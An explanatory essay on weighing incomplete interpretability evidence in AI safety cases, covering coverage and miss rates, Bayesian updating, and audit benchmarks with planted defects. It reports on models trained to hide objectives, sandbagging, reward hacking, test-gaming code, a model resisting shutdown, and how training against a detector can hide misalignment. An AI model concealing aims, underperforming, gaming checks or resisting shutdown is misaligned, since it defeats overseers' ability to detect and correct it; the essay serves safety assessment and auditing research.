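# Combining incomplete interpretability evidence numerically in AI assurance arguments

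## The claim, the evidence and the quantities to be combined

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write such cases (usually called "safety cases" in the AI literature) for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars, and since 2024 researchers have drafted them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available. Some of the evidence for an AI case can come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An interpretability check examines a model's internal activations or components for signs of a dangerous disposition, including one that the model's behaviour might not show. Because the check covers only part of the network and only some kinds of problem, a clean result, meaning that it found nothing, is some evidence of safety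 but incomplete. It is difficult to quantify how much this result adds to the evidence from behavioural tests and a record of use.

### What an assurance case contains

The British nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Before that, safety had mostly meant following fixed design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), connect the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rules did not push developers to assess their systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists four parts of a case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is assumed to be unsafe, and the developer must persuade the reviewer otherwise.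 In the paper's sketch of a case for a frontier model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million.

There is little hard evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues concede. They also report the complaint that a safety case can give false comfort, because a good one is difficult to write and review. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work.

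An assurance case might claim that a model has no concealed aim of sabotage. The defect here is the aim itself, whether or not the model has ever acted on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain how such a claim connects to evidence in Assurance 2.0, their method for building assurance cases. Each argument step uses subclaims to justify a parent claim, and evidence such as test records or measurements supports the lowest subclaims. For the sabotage claim, a developer might list the forms such an aim could take inside the network and argue, one by one, that the model has none of them. This justifies the parent claim only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby state this kind of condition as a sideclaim, which a reviewer can challenge directly. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that such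 conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

A developer first states what was measured, for example that a set of detectors ran on 50,000 conversations and none raised an alarm. The developer then infers the more useful claim, that the model has no sabotage aim of the kind those detectors look for, and this inference needs its own justification. Bloomfield and Rushby show how such an inference can go wrong with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to be a reason to armour the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the engines needed the armour, because the figures came only from planes that had survived, and planes with heavy engine damage had not come back. A clean interpretability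 result is similarly limited, since it describes only what the tools could read.

Feakins and colleagues find the link between claims and evidence weak in AI safety cases. In one published framework, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They also criticise these cases more broadly for relying on tests run shortly before release. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is one small part of the argument. That criticism applies with some force to the sabotage claim, because all the evidence considered here is gathered after training.

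People disagree about whether to put numbers on such an argument at all. Bloomfield and Rushby give a cautionary example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the confusion contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious misgivings about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking first that the argument is logically sound and only then assigning probabilities. *Confidence* in a claim is the assessor's subjective probability that it is true, and *doubt* is 1 minus that. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI and describes it as a reasonable choice where the assessor needs only a rough probabilistic analysis, which is probably as much precision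 as anyone should expect.

### What an interpretability check can reach

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two ways into a network. Researchers can take it apart and work out what each piece does, or they can start from a human concept and search for the piece that carries it. Three techniques matter most for a check on sabotage:

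- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes) to recognise a chosen concept, such as deception.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a combination of a few "features" out of a very large stock, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept.
- Circuit tracing follows the chain of components through which a network turns a particular input into a particular output.

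These interpretability methods all leave gaps. A single neuron, the obvious unit of study, tends to respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Researchers therefore have to find better units than the architecture supplies, and current methods for finding them lack solid theoretical foundations. Probes need a well-defined concept and carefully chosen training data, and they pick up correlations that may have little to do with what drives the model's behaviour. A probe trained on known examples of deceit may well miss other kinds.

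Even a striking result about a model's internals can have more than one interpretation. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described a language model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked for directions to the tower, the edited model gave train routes to Rome, as if the edit had replaced the original fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only overridden that fact with a stronger signal for Rome. If a prompt mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. Someone who had relied on the first interpretation to certify that dangerous knowledge was gone would have been wrong.

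Nanda's broader argument that year was that it is very hard to prove something is absent from a model. Finding a working mechanism for deception is definite evidence, but a researcher who finds none may have overlooked it, and nobody can say whether understanding 90% of the model would be enough or whether it would take 99.99%. When Wiblin suggested in the interview that the deception could be in the 10%, or the 1%, that no one understands, Nanda agreed that certainty was out of reach and added that people should not expect it from any field of safety. He wanted a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence, and said, "Mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". If researchers understood nearly all of a model, they could in principle run only the part they understood and discard the rest, but Nanda sees no path to understanding that much before competition forces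 the deployment of very capable systems.

Nanda's case for a portfolio allows that looking inside a model is not always the better method. When his team investigated a model that resisted being shut down, they first read its written reasoning, which suggested that the model took shutdown to conflict with its instruction to finish a set of maths problems. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown mattered more, and the resistance disappeared, so they did not use more complex tools. However, a behavioural audit, which looks for a defect only through a model's outputs and actions, also has a blind spot, because models are increasingly able to tell when someone is testing them and could behave well for that reason. By December 2025, when Nanda gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work that it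 could test on present models against concrete safety goals.

### Coverage, detection rate and miss rate

To give a clean result a numerical weight, an assessor needs to know how likely the check would be to come back clean even if the defect were present, which depends on two quantities.

*Coverage* is the probability-weighted share of the ways a defect could be present that the check is able to reach. The weights matter. Suppose an assessor can think of ten forms that a sabotage aim might take, and the check reaches nine of them. If the tenth is as likely as the other nine together, coverage is 50%. Nor is coverage the fraction of neurons or features that someone has inspected, because a defect need not be spread evenly through the network. (Software testers use the same word for the share of a program's code that their tests exercise, which is a different thing again.)

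*Detection rate* is the probability that the check finds a defect that lies within its coverage. Write *c* for coverage and *d* for detection rate. A defective model can pass the check in two ways. Its defect may lie out of reach, with probability 1 − *c*, or it may lie within reach and go unnoticed, with probability *c*(1 − *d*). The sum is the *miss rate*, the probability of a clean result when a defect is present:

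miss rate = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*) = 1 − *cd*

With coverage of 40% and a detection rate of 90%, the miss rate is 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, where the 0.60 comes from defects in the part that the check never reaches. A perfect detector with the same coverage would still miss 60% of defects, while doubling coverage to 80% at the same detection rate would reduce the miss rate to 28%. A developer who reports only the probe's 90% detection rate therefore omits coverage, which matters more in this example.

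### Doubt about a claim and the failure rate of a system

The model either has the aim of sabotage or lacks it, and a doubt of 10% about the sabotage claim measures the assessor's uncertainty about which is true. How often a model with that aim would act on it is a separate quantity, so the 10% does not mean that the model sabotages one task in ten.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the next toss, even of a coin known to be fair. This is *aleatory* uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. If the coin may be bent, its chance of landing heads is also uncertain. Many tosses will reduce this *epistemic* uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world.

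Chance of the first sort applies to software because the circumstances of use vary at random, as Rushby points out in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*. A bug that causes a failure will cause it every time the same circumstances recur, but whether a given use meets those circumstances is a matter of chance. Engineers call the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use the probability of failure on demand, or pfd.

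A system may also have no such bug at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, call software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment. An assessor cannot be certain that software is perfect but can assign a probability to its being perfect. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain had two protection systems. The primary system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to call it faultless, and it was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than one in a thousand. The secondary system was much simpler and did not depend on software, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest that an assessor could sensibly ask how probable it was that its design had no faults.

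People confuse the two quantities when both appear in the same case. For airliners, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They also consider an assessor who is 95% confident that the software contains no critical faults. The remaining 5% is the assessor's doubt, and it would be far too high as a failure rate for an airliner. The claim can also state a failure probability itself, as when an assessor is 95% confident that the pfd is below one in a million.

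If sabotage can come only from the defect, the chance of sabotage on the next use is the doubt multiplied by the pfd that the model would have if it were defective. If the doubt is 10% and a defective model would act on its aim once in 1,000 uses, that chance is one in 10,000. If a defective model would act only once in a million uses, the doubt is still 10%, but the chance falls to one in ten million.

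The same split determines how much a record of operation without detected sabotage can show. If uses are independent and alike, a model that sabotages one use in 1,000 would almost certainly be detected within 10,000 uses, but one that sabotages one in a million would have a 99% chance of going undetected. A model with a concealed aim might also wait for an opportunity that ordinary use never offers, in which case the assumption that uses are alike fails too.

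### The worked example

The same invented case illustrates every method of combining such evidence. A developer wants to claim that its model has no hidden goal of sabotage. It runs one interpretability check and one behavioural audit, and neither finds any sign of such a goal. The developer then releases the model for limited use. All the numbers are invented too.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Prior doubt (probability of the defect before any of this evidence) | 10% |
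| Interpretability check: coverage | 40% |
| Interpretability check: detection rate | 90% |
| Interpretability check: miss rate | 64% |
| Behavioural audit: miss rate | 30% |
| Chance that either one flags a sound model | 0 |
| Result of both | clean |
| Operation afterwards | 10,000 uses without incident |

Out of 100 models with the defect, the interpretability check would on average flag 36 and the behavioural audit 70. Setting the false-alarm rate to zero is a simplification that keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. Real checks do flag some sound models, but here every sound model passes.

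Two figures are deliberately left out of the table. The first is the number of defective models that both the check and the audit would miss, which could be anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 100. The second is the rate at which a defective model would commit sabotage in use. An assessor has to make assumptions about both or find a way to reason without them, and the credit given to the clean results depends on which method the assessor uses to do this.

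## How much a clean result from an incomplete check should change belief

If the prior doubt of 10% is accurate for a group of 1,000 models, 100 of them have the sabotage aim and 900 do not. The interpretability check flags 36 of the 100 and passes the other 64, along with all 900 sound models. Of the 964 models that pass, 64 have the aim. A clean result on this check alone, before counting the behavioural audit or any record of use, therefore lowers the doubt from 10% to 64/964, or 6.6%.

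### Bayes' rule with coverage in it

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary models. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the defect is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a doubt of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The odds after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result if the defect is present divided by its probability if the defect is absent. For a clean result, the first of these is the miss rate, 1 − *cd*. The second is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of sound models that the check flags. So:

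odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − *cd*) / (1 − *f*)

In the example, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.071, which is again a doubt of 6.6%. If the check also flagged 5% of sound models, the multiplier would be 0.64/0.95 = 0.67 and the doubt would be 7.0%. False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring because fewer sound models pass. If the check flagged sound models as often as defective ones, the multiplier would be 1 and a clean result would not change the doubt.

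Epidemiologists use this rule to judge whether a disease has been eliminated. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, estimated the probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio, given that surveillance had found no virus. They set the false alarm rate to zero because health workers follow up every positive result until they can confirm it. An AI developer could justify a zero rate in the same way, by fully investigating every alarm. But if investigators sometimes explain away a real defect, the developer has to count that as a miss and lower the detection rate accordingly.

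With no false alarms, the multiplier can never go below 1 − *c*, even with perfect detection. At 40% coverage, a perfect detector would still leave a doubt of 60/960, or 6.3%. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lower the doubt by less than half a percentage point. The formula also gives the coverage needed to reach a target. With perfect detection and no false alarms, bringing a doubt of 10% down to 5% with one clean result requires coverage of at least 53%, and bringing it down to 1% requires at least 91%.

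### What a positive finding is worth

When the check raises an alarm, the likelihood ratio is *cd*/*f*. Low coverage makes an alarm less likely, but the ratio can still be large if *f* is small. The table compares the example's coverage with a much lower one, using an initial doubt of 10% and a detection rate of 90%.

| Coverage | False alarm rate | Doubt after a clean result | Doubt after an alarm |
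|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 7.0% | 44% |
| 40% | 1% | 6.7% | 80% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 6.6% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 10.0% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 9.7% | 33% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 83% |

A check with 5% coverage provides almost no reassurance when it finds nothing, but an alarm from it can be serious evidence if it almost never flags a sound model. An alarm makes the defect more likely than not only if the false alarm rate *f* is below *cd* times the prior odds, which is 4% for the check in the example and 0.5% for the check with 5% coverage. When Neel Nanda says that a working mechanism for deception would be definite evidence, he is in effect assuming that *f* is close to zero for such a finding. That seems fair if researchers have traced the mechanism and shown that it drives the model's behavior, but it is much less fair for a probe score just over a threshold.

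The asymmetry results from low coverage, and other tests can have the opposite asymmetry. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a rare disease for which a single negative test makes it very likely that the disease is absent, while a single positive test is negligible evidence that it is present.

A developer also cannot expect, before running the check, that it will lower the doubt on average. In the worked example, the check has a 3.6% chance of raising an alarm, which would take the doubt to 100%, and a 96.4% chance of coming back clean, which would take it to 6.6%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the 10% the developer started with. A developer who is certain in advance that the result will be clean should therefore not lower the doubt when it is.

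### Partial searches and repeated ones

Search planners at sea have used the same quantities for decades. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), the chance that a search succeeds is the probability that the object is in the area searched, multiplied by the probability of detecting it if it is there, which is *cd* under other names. In one of the manual's examples, an area has a 75% chance of containing the object. Crews search it twice, with detection rates of 60% and then 70%, and find nothing. The chance of this result was 34%, made up of a 9% chance that the object was in the area but missed and a 25% chance that it was in water nobody had searched. Given that both searches failed, a third search of the same area, again with a 70% detection rate, would have about a 19% chance of success, while an equally good search of the unsearched water would have about a 51% chance.

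A lost object must be somewhere, but an AI model may have no defect at all. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) gives an update that works in both cases. It multiplies the probability of each possible location by the chance that the search would have missed the object there, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For an AI model, we can treat "no defect" as one more location, where a check without false alarms never finds anything. The example begins with a 4% chance of a defect that the check can reach, a 6% chance of one that it cannot reach and a 90% chance of none. After the clean result, these become 0.4%, 6.2% and 93.4%. The probability of a defect that the check cannot reach has risen slightly, and it now makes up 94% of the remaining probability of a defect.

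This is why running the same check again adds so little. Someone who counted every clean run as fresh evidence would multiply the odds by 0.64 each time, and would report a doubt of 4.4% after two runs and 0.13% after ten. But a defect that was out of reach in the first run is out of reach in all of them. Suppose, generously, that each run has a fresh 90% chance of finding a defect within reach. Then the miss rate after *n* runs is:

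(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Two runs give 0.604 and a doubt of 6.3%, and further runs cannot take the doubt below 6.25%. The first run flagged 36% of the original 100 defective models. Only 4 of the 64 that passed have a defect the check can detect, so a second run would flag about 6% of the 64.

Medical researchers call this effect conditional dependence. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, when two tests depend positively on each other, the second detects a smaller share of the infected people whom the first missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes independence between two tests, given the patient's true condition, as a strong assumption. It adds that the dependence is hard to estimate when studies have evaluated each test only on its own.

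Even a fresh 90% chance of detection is too high an estimate for a repeated interpretability check. A fixed probe gives the same output every time it reads the same activations, so a second run adds no evidence. New prompts produce new activations and give the probe some chance of catching what it missed, but probably less than 90%, because whatever hid the defect before may hide it again. Engineers who inspect structures for cracks and corrosion have a similar problem. Wintle, Sanderson and Schneider (2002), in *TWI Industrial Member Report Summary 750/2002*, warn that the assumptions behind the simple statistics of flaw detection often do not hold in practice.

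### When coverage is itself uncertain

Suppose the assessor does not know that coverage is exactly 40%, but thinks it is equally likely to be 10% or 70%, depending on whether the model stores a hidden aim in a form that current tools can read. The miss rate is then either 0.91 or 0.37. The average is 0.64, the same as if coverage were known to be 40%, because the miss rate, 1 − *cd*, is linear in *c*. The miss rate for repeated runs of one check is also linear in *c*. In both cases, the assessor needs only the mean coverage, provided that the detection rate does not vary with coverage.

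The shortcut of using the mean coverage fails when the coverage of different checks depends on the same unknown. Suppose the developer runs two checks with different tools, each with a 90% detection rate and the same uncertain coverage, and that the checks detect the defect independently once the coverage is known. An assessor who uses the mean coverage will calculate a joint miss rate of 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41. The correct figure is the average of 0.91² and 0.37², which is 0.48. The doubt after two clean results is therefore 5.1%, not 4.4%.

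With ten such checks, the error becomes serious. Using the mean coverage gives a doubt of 0.13%, while the correct calculation gives 2.1%, about sixteen times as much. The results differ because a clean result is also evidence about coverage. If the model is defective and the first check missed the defect, the tools probably have the lower coverage, and the expected coverage of the second check falls from 40% to about 27%. Almost all the doubt left after ten clean results comes from the possibility that coverage is very low.

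Stone and colleagues faced a shared unknown like this in their work on Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. For 31 days two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two recorders and heard nothing. Two later sonar searches also failed, and in July 2010 the French accident investigators asked the team for a map of the wreck's likely locations. The team estimated that a ship passing within 1,730 metres had a 77% chance of detecting at least one beacon, after allowing for the chance that the crash had destroyed them. Whenever a ship's path came that close to a location, they multiplied the location's probability by 0.23, the chance of detecting neither beacon.

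Under that rule, a location that ships passed twice keeps only about 5% of its original probability before rescaling. But the team's own estimates of beacon survival imply a 16% chance that both beacons were dead, in which case extra passes would not have helped. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered only one beacon with its recorder, and it gave no signal when they later connected it to a charged battery.

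The team had worried about the beacons and drawn a second map that assumed neither worked. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. Stone and colleagues write that they should have calculated the joint probability of beacon failure and wreck location. Their *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) adds that this would have allowed for both dead beacons and working beacons that the ships had missed. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the area as cleared.

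They handled the aerial search more cautiously. Aircraft had flown over the area for almost six days before anyone saw debris, which seemed odd if the flights were as effective as the standard tables implied. The team gave a 70% chance to the whole aerial search having been ineffective for some unknown reason, and applied this once to all the flights together. This meant that repeated flights over a location could not reduce its probability, before rescaling, below 70% of its earlier value. An assessor of interpretability evidence can likewise assign a single probability to all the tools sharing a blind spot. An interpretability check and a behavioural audit look for different kinds of sign, so how far they share a blind spot is a separate question.

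### Coverage of what?

Interpretability researchers often report how much of a network their tools account for. For a sparse autoencoder, a common measure is *variance explained*, the share of the variation in a model's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. This figure can overstate the coverage, because an aim that is rarely active may contribute almost nothing to the variation, and the autoencoder could leave it out and still explain most of the variance. Suppose an autoencoder explains 80% of the variance, but the assessor thinks there is only a 30% chance that a sabotage aim would show up in the part it reproduces. With a detection rate of 90%, a clean result lowers the probability of a sabotage aim from 10% to 7.5%. Using 80% as the coverage would lower it to 3.0%.

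Counting neurons or features has the same fault. Nightingale and colleagues avoided the equivalent mistake when assessing polio surveillance in Nigeria's 774 local government areas. For wastewater testing, they estimated coverage as the share of each area's people who lived within five kilometres of a sampling site. They then adjusted for where polio was more likely to be circulating, so surveillance in a high-risk area counted for more than the same surveillance in a low-risk one.

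After 23 months without a detection from July 2014, the method gives an 85% probability that Nigeria was free of wild polio. The virus was still present, and was detected again in the north-eastern state of Borno in July 2016. When officials declared it eliminated in 2020, the probability was 98%. Nightingale and colleagues regard both figures as consistent with what happened. That is fair, because an event with a 15% probability should happen about one time in seven, but two periods in one country are a weak test of whether the probabilities are accurate.

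A partial inspection can sometimes support a conclusion about the uninspected part. *Application of extreme value analysis to corrosion mapping data* (2009) describes an oil platform where engineers estimated the condition of an inaccessible stretch of pipe from ultrasonic measurements of the stretches they could reach. *Partial coverage inspection of corroded engineering components using extreme value analysis* explains the usual method. Engineers divide the scanned surface into equal blocks, take the minimum thickness in each, fit a statistical distribution to those minimums, and use it to extrapolate to a larger area.

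This is reasonable if the same process corrodes both the hidden and the visible pipe. The same case is hard to make for a hidden aim, because the features that researchers' tools can read are not a random sample of the network, and there may be only one defect to find. If an aim in an unreadable part of the network would leave traces in a readable part, the check can detect it, so it already counts towards coverage.

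Coverage depends on the assessor's own probabilities, which can be wrong. In *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan* (2026), Hong distinguishes a search plan's real chance of success from its chance according to the searcher's beliefs, and gives examples where the plan that is best by those beliefs is not actually the best. If the real coverage of the check in the example were 10%, a clean result would justify a doubt of 9.2%, even though the developer correctly calculated 6.6% from the assumed coverage. Detection rates can also be wrong when people apply them in a new setting. HSE's *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, a report from the British safety regulator, notes that inspectors have applied curves developed for pipes to plates. Developers can measure detection rates in test models by planting known defects,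 but they still have to judge how likely each kind of defect is in a real model.

### When training moves defects out of reach

So far the developer has used the check only to test a finished model. If the developer also trains the model to pass it, the coverage from before training no longer applies. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A developer has a list of training methods, 90% of which produce a misaligned AI. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another method, then by Bayes' rule the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

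Suppose instead that the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test, and that a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. According to the post, the chance of misalignment is then probably about 10%, the same as with no test, because training has turned detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. The post acknowledges that this second estimate is an expectation about how training behaves and does not follow from the mathematics.

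In the worked example, training against the interpretability check would affect the 36 models in every 1,000 that the check would have flagged. If training removed the aim from all 36, the doubt would fall to 6.4%. If all 36 kept the aim but the check could no longer detect it, the doubt would stay at 10%. If training removed the aim from half of them and only hid it in the rest, the doubt would be 8.2%. Every model passes in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from the clean result which one happened. Any reduction in doubt has to come from separate evidence about what the training did.

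Holding the check back until the end only partly avoids this problem. After a failure, developers look at what went wrong and adjust their training method, which puts some pressure on the model to pass. According to the post, people can overfit to a test they use this way, but the effect is much weaker than that of training on the test directly. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to drawing a sharp line between the two uses. It argues that ordinary training objectives already correlate with many signs of alignment, and that some of those signs are more useful in training while others are better held back for testing. The objection is sound, but a developer who wants to claim the 6.6% still needs to show that nothing in training rewarded the model for passing this check.

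## Measuring the detection rate and coverage of an interpretability check

A developer with a real model has to measure the coverage and detection rate or defend them as a judgement, whereas the worked example uses invented values. Experiments with planted defects can give at least a rough detection rate, but coverage is harder to measure.

### Planted defects and blind auditors

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known defect. A developer could use model organisms to measure a detection rate in five steps:

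1. Train a set of models with different planted defects, and a similar set of sound models.
2. Confirm that each planted defect is really there, without using the check under test.
3. Give all the models, unlabelled, to auditors who have fixed tools and a fixed amount of time.
4. Count how many defective models the auditors flag, and how many sound ones.
5. Report both rates with an interval that reflects the number of models.

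Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The team also trained the language model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who did not know the objective, searched for it with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, which the successful teams had relied on heavily.

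Three finds in four trials give an observed detection rate of 75%, but at one-sided 95% confidence they support only the claim that the true rate is above about 25%. If the true rate is *d*, the chance of at least three finds in four independent trials is 4*d*³(1 − *d*) + *d*⁴, which equals 5% when *d* is about 25%.

Even that overstates the evidence, because all four teams searched the same model for the same objective. Their results give some evidence of how much auditors differ, but almost none of how much defects differ, since there was only one planted defect. The game also had no defect-free models, so it could not measure false alarms.

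If the detection rate is *d*, the chance that auditors miss nothing in *n* trials is *dⁿ*. To rule out a given rate, the developer needs enough trials without a miss to bring this chance down to 5% at that rate. Ruling out a rate of 90% takes 29 models.

| Detection rate to be shown, at 95% confidence | Independent planted models needed, no misses | Needed if auditors miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
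| 75% | 11 | 18 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The same numbers apply to false alarms. The developer must run a check on 59 sound models without an alarm to show that its false alarm rate is below 5%, and on 299 to show that the rate is below 1%.

An assessor can use the expected detection rate in Bayes' rule instead of the lower bound. If all detection rates seemed equally likely before the trials, three finds in four trials give an expected rate of 67%. With 40% coverage and no false alarms, a clean result then lowers a doubt of 10% to 7.5%, compared with 9.1% using the lower bound of 25%.

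*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well as sandbagging ones, which deliberately underperform on some tests. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones. The sound models had harmless odd habits, such as switching languages, that might mislead an auditor. The blue team, acting as auditors, spent up to 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompting and deception probes. They caught one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. They then had up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

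One detection in two trials is compatible with any detection rate above 2.5%. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. The game is more informative about false alarms. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but the harmless habits also triggered them. A developer who tests a check only on defective models or ordinary sound models would miss this problem.

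### What looking inside adds

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. Each behaviour was planted in four copies, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

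With nothing but an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool was also behavioural. A second model wrote many varied opening passages, the target model continued them as plain text, and the agent read the results. This raised success to 58.0%. The effect of tools that use the model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success from adding an internal tool |
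|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Roughly none |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

An internal tool can make the agent worse by taking up its attention. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The agent's success rate with this tool fell to 22.3%.

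Internal tools sometimes found what chatting missed. For one of the models biased against AI regulation, the chat-only agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) raised it to 14, but two of the behavioural tools reached 15. Comparing the autoencoder only with plain chat would have exaggerated the case for using internal tools.

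*Pando* (2026), another benchmark built from model organisms, addresses this problem by comparing each internal tool with a behavioural method given the same budget and transcript. When a model explained its decisions faithfully, prompting it worked at least as well as every internal method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Parrack and colleagues apply a similar standard to probes by measuring how much better a monitor does with the probe's scores than without them.

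The 58.0%, or any other success rate for a whole investigation, is therefore not the detection rate of the interpretability check. The agent could chat in every run, so some of its successes with an internal tool did not depend on the tool. If the developer also runs a separate behavioural audit, crediting those successes to interpretability would count the same evidence twice in the assurance argument.

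A detection rate also depends on who uses the tool. One AuditBench model was trained to cheat on programming problems by writing code that passes only the specific tests. The autoencoder identified features for competitive programming, which were a direct clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never found the cheating. A better investigator might have found it with the same tool.

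AuditBench's effective sample is also smaller than its number of runs suggests. Each set of tools gets 896 runs, which would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. They are far from independent, because some behaviours are easier to find than others. The chat-only agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. For estimating how well a tool would do on a new kind of defect, the sample size that matters most is the number of behaviours, which is 14. If a tool found all 14, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 81%. Treating the 56 models as independent would overstate that bound as 95%.

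Two other features of the design make the results hard to apply to a real audit. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows that it is looking for one, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate. The planted behaviour may also be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and at least 20 percentage points more often than an ordinary model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an auditor misses the behaviour in one of the other six, it is unclear whether the auditor failed or the behaviour was too weak to find.

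### How accurate deception probes are

A probe is easier to test than an investigator, because researchers can run it on thousands of labelled responses. They usually report its accuracy as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Early probes on Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.96 and 0.999, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, though they partly responded to conversations that were merely about deception.

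A high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate. To use a probe, a developer has to choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm, and because most conversations are honest, the false alarm rate has to be low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the deceptive cases. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it detected only 18.9%.

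Small errors in setting the threshold matter for the same reason. The paper that introduced the early Llama probes reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the correction, the rate was 73.2%.

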